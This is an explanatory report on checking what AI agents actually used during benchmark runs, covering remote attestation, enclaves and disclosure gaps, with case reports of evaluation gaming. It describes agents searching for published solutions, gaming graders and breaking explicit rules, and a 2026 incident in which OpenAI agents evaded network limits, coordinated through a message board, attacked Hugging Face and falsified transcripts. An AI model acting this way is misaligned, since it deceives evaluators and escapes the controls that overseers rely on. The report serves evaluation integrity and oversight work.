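# Verifying what an AI agent actually used during an evaluation run

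## What an evaluation run consists of and how attestation works

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies and outside testers measure agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. An evaluation run is one execution of an agent on such a set of tasks, and its score appears in product announcements, on leaderboards and in safety assessments. The score depends on which model answered, what tools it had, what it reached over the network and how much computing it used, but the number alone does not show any of these. Readers usually have only the account of the company that built the agent.

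Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer proves to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded. It originated outside AI. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes its use for admitting laptops to a corporate network and for checking the devices that read fingerprints at login. In an evaluation run, a statement signed by a processor can replace some of what would otherwise rest on the AI company's word.

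### One run and what may differ from the published account

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, is a public benchmark of command-line work such as building an operating-system kernel from source. A run starts with a one-line command that names the task set, the agent software and the model. The run is executed by a framework called Harbor, whose documentation defines a task as an instruction, a container (a closed-off software environment with its own files and programs) and a test script. The agent reads the instruction and works in the container for up to eight hours, running commands and editing files. The test script then determines whether it passed. According to Snorkel AI, one of the companies that support the benchmark, the tests in version 2.0 checked only the container's final state, not the commands that produced it. Two agents can therefore pass the same task in very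 different ways.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tasks, passes on its tool calls and records the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades the results.

If a developer announces that its agent solved 80% of the tasks, the score may come from a different model than the one announced, or from the same model run under different conditions. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, sent the same science questions to the same open models through several hosting companies and got different scores. One host never received the correct setting for reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high versions of a model performed alike. The error was unintentional, and the model's name was correct throughout.

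The harness and its tools matter at least as much. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% in a neutral one, with margins of error of about two points.

Network access is a setting too. Harbor's *Network Policy* lets a task's author choose full access, no access, or a list of permitted addresses, and the choice can vary by phase. A restriction on the agent's working phase does not apply while Harbor installs the agent, because the installer may need to download things. A developer could therefore truthfully report a restricted run without disclosing what entered the container beforehand. This matters because solutions to public benchmarks circulate online, and Terminal-Bench's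 maintainers have already caught agents fetching them.

The computing used in a run includes tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), memory and processor time. One model used 21.6 billion tokens on its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, while another used 6.5 billion. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and task set under six resource limits. The loosest limit gave a score 6 percentage points above the tightest. Fewer crashes explain part of the gap. But once the limit passed three times the recommended amount, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the agent to solve tasks.

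Lastly, the run in the announcement may not have been the only one. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@k. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5 this is 97%, so reporting a best-of-five result as a single try would make an agent that succeeds half the time appear to succeed almost every time. Picking the best of several whole runs inflates the score less, but still enough to be useful to a developer. If repeated runs scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average about 2.3 points above it.

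### Who controls the machine

Three parties have a stake in the score. The developer built the model or agent and benefits from a good result. The evaluator sets or runs the test and vouches for the result. The reader, who may be a customer, regulator or journalist, sees the score afterwards and has to decide how to interpret it.

When a developer tests its own agent, it controls every machine involved and writes any logs it hands over. The developer is also the evaluator, so the reader has no separate evaluator to ask about the run.

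More often an outside evaluator runs the harness on its own machines and reaches the model through an API, a connection to computers that the developer or a hosting company operates. Epoch AI works this way for several of its benchmarks. The evaluator knows which tools it supplied and how many runs it made, but it cannot see which model answers or how much computing goes into an answer. Ready-made agent products can hide still more. Epoch AI notes that some adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can neither see nor correct. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out, the evaluator's test questions also reach the developer in readable form, and they may leak into later training.

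An evaluator that holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run everything itself. It can download the weights of open models. Evaluators rarely get the weights of proprietary models, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Even when the evaluator has the weights, the reader must still take the evaluator's word.

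Evidence that the right software ran must be something that whoever controls the machine cannot forge, so that person's assurance does not help. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, illustrates this with an imaginary helper called Phil. Bursell wants Phil to run a program in protected hardware because he does not trust Phil not to tamper with it. Phil reports that he has done so, but Bursell would have to trust Phil to accept that report.

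### The parts of an attestation

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single byte gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. In *Cryptographic attestation*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the hash of a small sample program begins with 7fb5c55b and is 96 characters long.

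A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the document was signed with the matching private key and has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip or company. Certificates can form a chain, in which a manufacturer's master key is used to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which is then used to sign the certificate for the key inside a single chip.

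A valid signature may still be old. To rule this out, the checking party sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and requires it back inside the signed document. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the document must have been signed after the request. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be older than the signature and may date back to when the machine started.

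An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who inspects the memory from outside finds only encrypted data. However, researchers have broken enclaves on several commercial chips.

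The measurement is a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. Machines usually compute it in layers. The start-up code hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the operating-system kernel, and so on up to the application. AWS provides separate hashes for the complete image, the kernel and the application. If the owner starts an AWS enclave in debug mode, these hashes are all zeros, so a verifier cannot use them.

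An attestation report is a signed document containing the measurement and any data that the program inside the enclave supplies for inclusion. AWS also includes a timestamp and the name of the hash function.

The root of trust is the key or party that a verifier has to trust without checking. In an Intel or AMD processor, it rests on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip and on the manufacturer's certificates for the keys the chip derives from those numbers. A verifier can follow the chain up to the manufacturer but no further. Trask and colleagues state the resulting assumption that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, or the secrets to leak.

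The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. It is larger than people tend to expect. If the measured operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator can log in after the chip has signed the report and change the program, and the report will show no sign of the change. Enclave software therefore usually runs without remote login, a keyboard or a screen.

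A measurement by itself shows only that some fixed piece of software is running. With a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild the software from its published source into an identical file, compute the expected measurement, and read the source to see what the program does. An evaluator who lacks the skill can rely on others, because one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, because chip makers keep their processor firmware closed.

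### Attestation step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write the procedure in a compact notation that suits an evaluation run. Let *f* be the public harness, *x* the tasks and *s* anything the developer wants to keep secret, such as the model's weights. The run produces the result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). With a nonce added, the steps are these:

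1. The evaluator rebuilds *f* from source and notes the expected measurement.
2. The operator of the machine loads *f* into an enclave, and the platform hashes it while loading. This gives the actual measurement *m*.
3. The evaluator sends a nonce.
4. The harness runs the tasks, computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and requests an attestation report that includes *d* and the nonce.
5. The platform signs *m*, *d* and the nonce with a key that the operator cannot reach.
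6. The evaluator checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the last step: the signature must lead back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the expected one, and the nonce must be fresh. Jin and colleagues add a fourth check, which compares *d* with a hash of the tasks and result that the evaluator received.

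The argument depends mainly on step 4. The chip cannot check that *d* describes the true result, and it would sign any other value the program supplied. The evaluator can rely on *d* because *m* identifies the program and the program's source shows that it hashes the real tasks and the real result. Someone who checks the signature without knowing what *f* does learns very little.

Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the attester, whoever checks the report the verifier, and the reader of the score the relying party. The reader does not need to handle any cryptography. The developer can take the report to a verifier once and then show the verdict to every reader, as a traveller shows a passport. Alternatively, the reader can receive the raw report and forward it to a verifier, as an employer does with a background check. In that case the reader, rather than the developer, chooses the verifier.

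Suppose a developer alters one file in the public harness. The harness's search tool normally looks only through the documentation supplied with each task, and the developer adds a line that lets it also consult a stored list of answers. When the machine loads this version, the hashes of the application and the complete image change, but the kernel's hash stays the same, so the evaluator sees the mismatch and knows which layer to inspect. If the developer replaces the measurement in the report with the expected one, the signature is no longer valid. If it sends an old report from a run of the unmodified harness, the nonce is wrong. If it runs the unmodified harness but raises the score afterwards, *d* no longer matches.

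Jin and colleagues tried three such manipulations on a working system, an agent whose guardrail (a program that screens its answers) ran in an AWS enclave. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a wrong measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the report invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the agent's answer broke the match with *d* in all 100 trials. These trials tested whether the system works as designed, and did not include attacks on the chip or a search for vulnerabilities in the measured program.

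The example also depends on the tool file being part of what the machine measured. If the harness had downloaded the file after starting, *m* would have stayed the same, and the change would have been visible only if the harness was written to hash its downloads and add them to *d*. Attestation can identify the model if the weights are inside the enclave and the harness hashes them. If the harness calls a model through an API instead, the report covers the call but does not establish what answered it. The record includes network traffic and token counts only if the measured software controls or counts them. A report about one run contains no information about the developer's undisclosed runs.

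### Confidentiality and integrity

Enclaves offer two guarantees that people often treat as one. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the enclave can read the data. Integrity means that a specific program produced a given output. Trask and colleagues call these privacy and veracity, respectively.

Confidentiality and proof of which program ran can exist without each other. An enclave may hide everything from the cloud company while running a program that the evaluator has never seen, and that program could fake the score or send the test questions to the developer. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the memory but doesn't restrict what the program inside does. Conversely, Jin and colleagues assumed that the developer can read every question and answer, and their system still proves that the guardrail ran.

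Integrity matters most to the reader of a score. Confidentiality matters more to the developer and the evaluator, because it lets them put the model's weights and the secret questions on a machine that neither fully trusts. Integrity has a narrow meaning here. Bicakci stresses that attestation certifies which model and rubric processed an input, not that the judgment was good, so a badly designed benchmark yields a bad score even when the attestation report is flawless.

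### The main platforms

Most work on attested evaluation uses a handful of commercial products. Several of them protect virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical computer under the control of a program called a hypervisor.

| Platform | What it protects | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One application, or a part of it, on an otherwise ordinary computer | Intel |
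| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine, including its operating system | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine, against both reading and tampering by the hypervisor | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A stripped-down virtual machine beside a customer's rented server | AWS |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs, such as the H100 | The model and data while a graphics processor works on them | Nvidia |

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also lists products from ARM and IBM. AWS differs from the other vendors in the table because it rents out the machine, measures the software and signs the report. An evaluator who distrusts Amazon therefore gains nothing from a Nitro report, whereas a TDX report from a rented server involves a second company. The security firm Trail of Bits studied the Nitro platform, and its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) found the documentation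 thin and the tools immature, and advised builders to minimize implicit trust relationships.

Large language models run on graphics processors, so an enclave on the main processor alone does not cover the model's computation. Trask and colleagues therefore combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesting parts a composite device, and a verifier has to appraise every part before it can trust the device.

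## Case reports and log audits of undeclared help in evaluations

Developers have entered specially tuned models in public rankings, and agents have looked up published answers during tests. Both are gaming, which means raising a score in ways that the test excludes or the report does not declare. A developer knows when it has chosen which model or result to publish, but it may not know that its agent copied a solution from the internet, so even an honest developer can publish an inflated score.

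### A developer's choice of what to publish

The best-documented developer case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models run by LMArena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. The Arena tests conversation rather than agents, but developers have the same opportunities to game both.

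In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered a chat-tuned version of Maverick, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, in the Arena. It differed from the Maverick model that anyone could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the name was accurate but that there was no notice that the results did not apply to the downloadable model. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the ranking.

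Meta was also rumored to have trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Both statements can be true, since a team can switch models between benchmarks without training any of them on the test sets. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, but his account fits what LMArena had already established about Maverick.

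Meta had also tried many versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled Arena contests from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private Meta variants, plus 16 more on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10. Developers did not have to publish the results of private variants, so they could test many and show only the best. Meta did not address this practice in either of its replies about Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer with its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

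Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result, as choosing the best of several runs does, because each rating is based on a limited number of votes and is therefore partly luck. Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

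LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their ratings is only noise. That is correct, but a developer that always publishes the higher of two noisy ratings still gets a higher published rating, on average, than if it had tested only one copy.

The size of the gain from picking the best of several variants is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 variants is on average 1.87 standard deviations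 above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. A 50-point gain from 20 variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27, while LMArena's 11 points from 50 imply about 5.

Much of this gap arises because the two sides count different things. LMArena counts the effect of luck, which later votes correct, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues also includes real differences between variants, which later votes do not remove. LMArena approves of developers using the Arena to find their best model. But a developer with 27 attempts has more chances than a developer with one to find a version that happens to please Arena voters, and the published rating does not show the number of attempts.

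LMArena also rejects the charge of favoritism. It says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Agents that look up the answer

Some agents get help that neither the developer nor the evaluator intended. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, call this evaluation cheating. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also calls this cheating, and adds that the word does not necessarily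 imply an intent to deceive.

The most detailed audit of such behavior concerns Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions. Each task hides a string of text, called a flag, which the agent should obtain by exploiting a weakness in a program. Competitors have published solutions to many of the tasks online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. All the agents used the same harness and had web search, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task.

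Each of the 22 models attempted all 23 tasks under three conditions, giving 1,518 transcripts. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard instruction told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe instruction listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The team excluded 23 transcripts because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without acting under the standard instruction.

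The audit had four stages. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and classified the agent's actions. A conventional program then searched for suspicious patterns that the judge might have missed, such as the name of a competition in a web search. The judge reconsidered the cases in which the two disagreed, and a human reviewer decided any that were still unresolved. The audit counted searching for the solution to a particular task as cheating, but not general research on a hacking technique.

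| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | Tasks passed | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Rate of clean solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

At baseline, the pass rate was 41.5%, but the rate of clean solutions was 26.1%. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no tasks, cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, only 2 of them cleanly.

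However, the lower figure can understate what a model is able to solve without help. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard instruction it passed 20, all cleanly, so it could evidently have solved many of the tasks for which it had looked up help. Other passes did depend on cheating. Models passed two of the tasks a total of 18 times, but never cleanly under any instruction.

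It is also debatable whether the baseline figure shows misconduct, because the harness supplied a search tool and nobody had told the agents not to use it for this purpose. Their searches spoiled the measurement but broke no instruction. The severe instruction did forbid such searches, and eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. In seven cases, a model's written reasoning mentioned the rule before the model broke it. The kind of cheating also changed. Tasks with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while tasks in which agents looked for the answer on the test machine itself rose from 15 to 20.

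Every combination of model, task and instruction ran only once. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about 4 of the 23 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Kouremetis wrote in a blog post that anti-cheating instructions increased cheating in four models, but in the full paper the team could not distinguish such increases from noise.

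### Why the counts differ

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's logs. CAISI identified four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts, or 3.4%.

CAISI calculated its percentage from all logs, while the Meerkat study used only successful ones. By CAISI's method, Dreadnode's baseline rate is 15.4% (78 of 506 transcripts), about 50 times CAISI's figure. By the Meerkat study's method, it is 37.1%, 11 times that study's figure. The different denominators therefore explain only a small part of the gap between Dreadnode's rate and the other two.

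Kouremetis and colleagues also attribute some of the gap to the fact that they counted failed attempts. That affects the 33.0% figure but cannot affect the 37.1%, which covers only passes. The difference in how the audits treated searches matters more. Dreadnode counted a search for a known solution even if it returned nothing, whereas the Meerkat study counted only confirmed downloads of solutions. An agent that searched without success and then solved the task unaided would count as cheating only in Dreadnode's audit.

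The set-ups also differed. CAISI reviewed logs it had collected for other purposes, many of them from older models such as GPT-4o. CAISI's agents reached the internet through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had a search tool ready to use. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have included instructions against cheating by default. Their results make this plausible, since the share of cheated passes fell to 5.9% under the severe instruction, close to the Meerkat figure.

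CAISI's figures are also lower bounds. Human reviewers confirmed each reported case, but the AI tool that selected cases for them may have missed others. Cheating also varied by benchmark. On a partly private set of tasks about known software flaws, CAISI found that models had succeeded by gaming the grader in 4.8% of logs. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded.

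AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts cheating attempts on the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, which have explicit rules. It reports that every model tested broke or went outside those rules at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In Dreadnode's study, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% under the standard instruction and 8.7% under the severe one. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools, instructions and counting rule were used.

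### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past the limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

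OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents communicated through an improvised message board. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

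Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though the ones that the investigators found were easy to spot.

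The incident shows a weakness in using recorded settings to verify a run. OpenAI had switched internet access off, so an accurate configuration file would have listed it as off. Only a record of network traffic could have shown that the agents had got around the setting.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests. It discovered the wider intrusion on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack.

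OpenAI uses automatic monitors to check the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. When it later tested its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left out of the evaluations protections that it gives to customers. In later tests, the public ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

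AISI has seen similar persistence on a smaller scale. A misconfiguration once made one of its tasks impossible to solve, and the model under test tried so hard to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert, though the attempt failed.

OpenAI supplied the evidence for the METR and Redwood investigation. According to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reproduced, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many to read in full. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators used AI agents for part of the analysis and judged them to have "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

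The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them about $400,000 in credits for its models. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. They did not see OpenAI's account before publication or check its claims. Their findings on the agents' behavior are therefore stronger independent evidence than OpenAI's account of its own response. METR has since called for investigations with wider access, including the ability to search training data, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

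### What transcripts can show

Evaluators can count cheating only because transcripts record the messages and tool calls in a run. A table of passes and failures would have shown the 78 cheated passes in Dreadnode's study as ordinary successes. Yet four of the developers in that study publish cybersecurity evaluations, and none of them reports auditing those evaluations for cheating.

Reading the transcripts takes a lot of work. Dreadnode's transcripts averaged about 111 messages, and its AI judge tended to miss evidence in those with more than 100, so the team added the other stages. CAISI warns that spot checks may overlook infrequent cheating. If a fraction *q* of logs contains cheating, a reviewer who reads *n* logs at random will miss every case with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. At CAISI's rate of 0.3%, a reviewer who reads 100 logs has a 74% chance of finding no cheating, and would have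 to read about 1,000 to reduce that chance to 5%.

An evaluator cannot make up for this by asking the model. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from that part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but acknowledges that the review cannot guarantee this.

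Some evidence lies outside the transcript. On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered an incident in one of its own evaluations when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its side of the July attack. Because the developer does not keep these records, comparing them with the developer's transcripts can reveal missing or false entries in either.

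Most evaluations have no such second record. A developer that runs the test and keeps the only log can delete an embarrassing passage before an audit. Tamper-evident logs can expose later changes but do not prove that the original entries were true. Even an accurate model name may give readers too little information, as the Maverick entry showed.

Auditors can also examine only the runs they know about. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants because those variants were answering members of the public, so the team could collect about 5,800 contests and see which models took part. If a developer tests 27 variants on its own machines, outsiders cannot sample them, and the log of the one run it publishes may be complete and accurate without showing that the other 26 variants existed.

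## What evaluation reports disclose about settings and computing

Most readers find a score in a paper, a launch announcement or a leaderboard entry and never see a transcript, so they know only the settings that the publisher chose to list.

### A survey of twelve benchmark papers

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) started from two reports on SWE-bench Verified whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading it was still unclear which one to cite.

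The survey scores the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks on how fully they describe their own evaluations. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older static benchmarks, which pose fixed problems and need no tools. A paper gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each field that applies to it, and its overall score is the unweighted average.

| Field | What it asks for | Agent papers | Static papers |
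|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, hash of the environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category and task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

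None of the eight agent papers gives a hash of the container the agent worked in. Several instead give a tag, a label such as "latest" that the container's owner can later attach to different contents, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get a different environment without noticing. *Position* (2026), an article on coding benchmarks, argues that leaderboards should require an environment hash with every submission.

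No agent paper discloses how much computing its test runs used. AgentBench comes closest, with an approximate number of calls to the model. The rater considered giving half a mark for this but decided against it. Among the static papers, only MBPP, a set of short programming problems, gets full marks for computing, and that is for reporting the amount used in training.

In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the agent average would be slightly lower, at 0.36, without the harness field, which static papers do not have. This contradicts their suggestion that the field lowers the average.

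The survey is a pilot. One person scored every paper in a single pass, and some scores were debatable. SWE-bench got 0 for its harness because the original paper tested models without one, but a second rater might have marked the field as not applicable. For two agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the rater had only the abstract and the code repository's introduction. The sample consists of papers that introduce benchmarks, some several years old, so the survey does not measure what developers disclose when they launch a model.

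### What developers publish with a new model

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on the tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash, is a typical current example. It gives the model's exact API name and states that scores are pass@1 with default sampling settings unless marked otherwise. For OSWorld-Verified, in which an agent operates a desktop computer, Google also reports the screen resolution, the step limit (100) and the number of runs averaged (five). Google computed this score itself, but for a few other benchmarks it used Gemini results supplied by outsiders, such as the researchers behind the tool-use test Toolathlon.

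Google also computed its own score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, using "an internal version of the Antigravity harness". Outsiders without that version cannot repeat the run. Scores for competing models come from their developers unless Google's note gives another source, so the models in one row of the comparison may have run in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard figures in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's note gives no token counts, costs or memory limits for any benchmark.

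The meaning of a score can also change from one note to the next. In Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the results on a set of physics problems are pass@8, meaning a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Another Gemini model judged the answers. Google discloses both facts, but a reader who sees only the chart could easily miss them.

Anthropic disclosed more about Claude Mythos Preview's 82% score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to a public summary of the results, the model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, with a budget of one million tokens per task. The summary also names the harness and gives the time limit, the guaranteed memory and processor allowance, and the resource limit at which the system would stop a container.

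Some disclosures are wrong by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed "max" as the effort setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days after publication. In a footnote to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the launch page for a later model, Anthropic explains that the labs' scores on one cybersecurity benchmark are based on different tasks.

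Developers sometimes leave tasks out as well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If an agent solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

### How far the harness moves a score

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of similar strength in three harnesses, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The improved harness retried failed tool calls and compressed long conversations, which the minimal harness did not do. The full harness also checked each step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Every run had a limit of 50 steps. The scores are percentages averaged over two runs.

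| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

If the developer of GLM-5.1 announced its 65.5% score from the full harness alongside GPT-5.4's 55.0% from the minimal one, GLM-5.1 would appear to lead by 10.5 points. Its lead is 2 points when both models use the full harness, so the other 8.5 points come from giving GPT-5.4 a weaker harness. GLM-5.1 trails by 2.5 points when both use the minimal harness. Both published scores would be accurate, and readers could discover the problem only if the announcement named both harnesses.

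Even the 2-point lead is doubtful, because each score in the table is based on 200 attempts and 2 points is a difference of four attempts. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of individual SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted.

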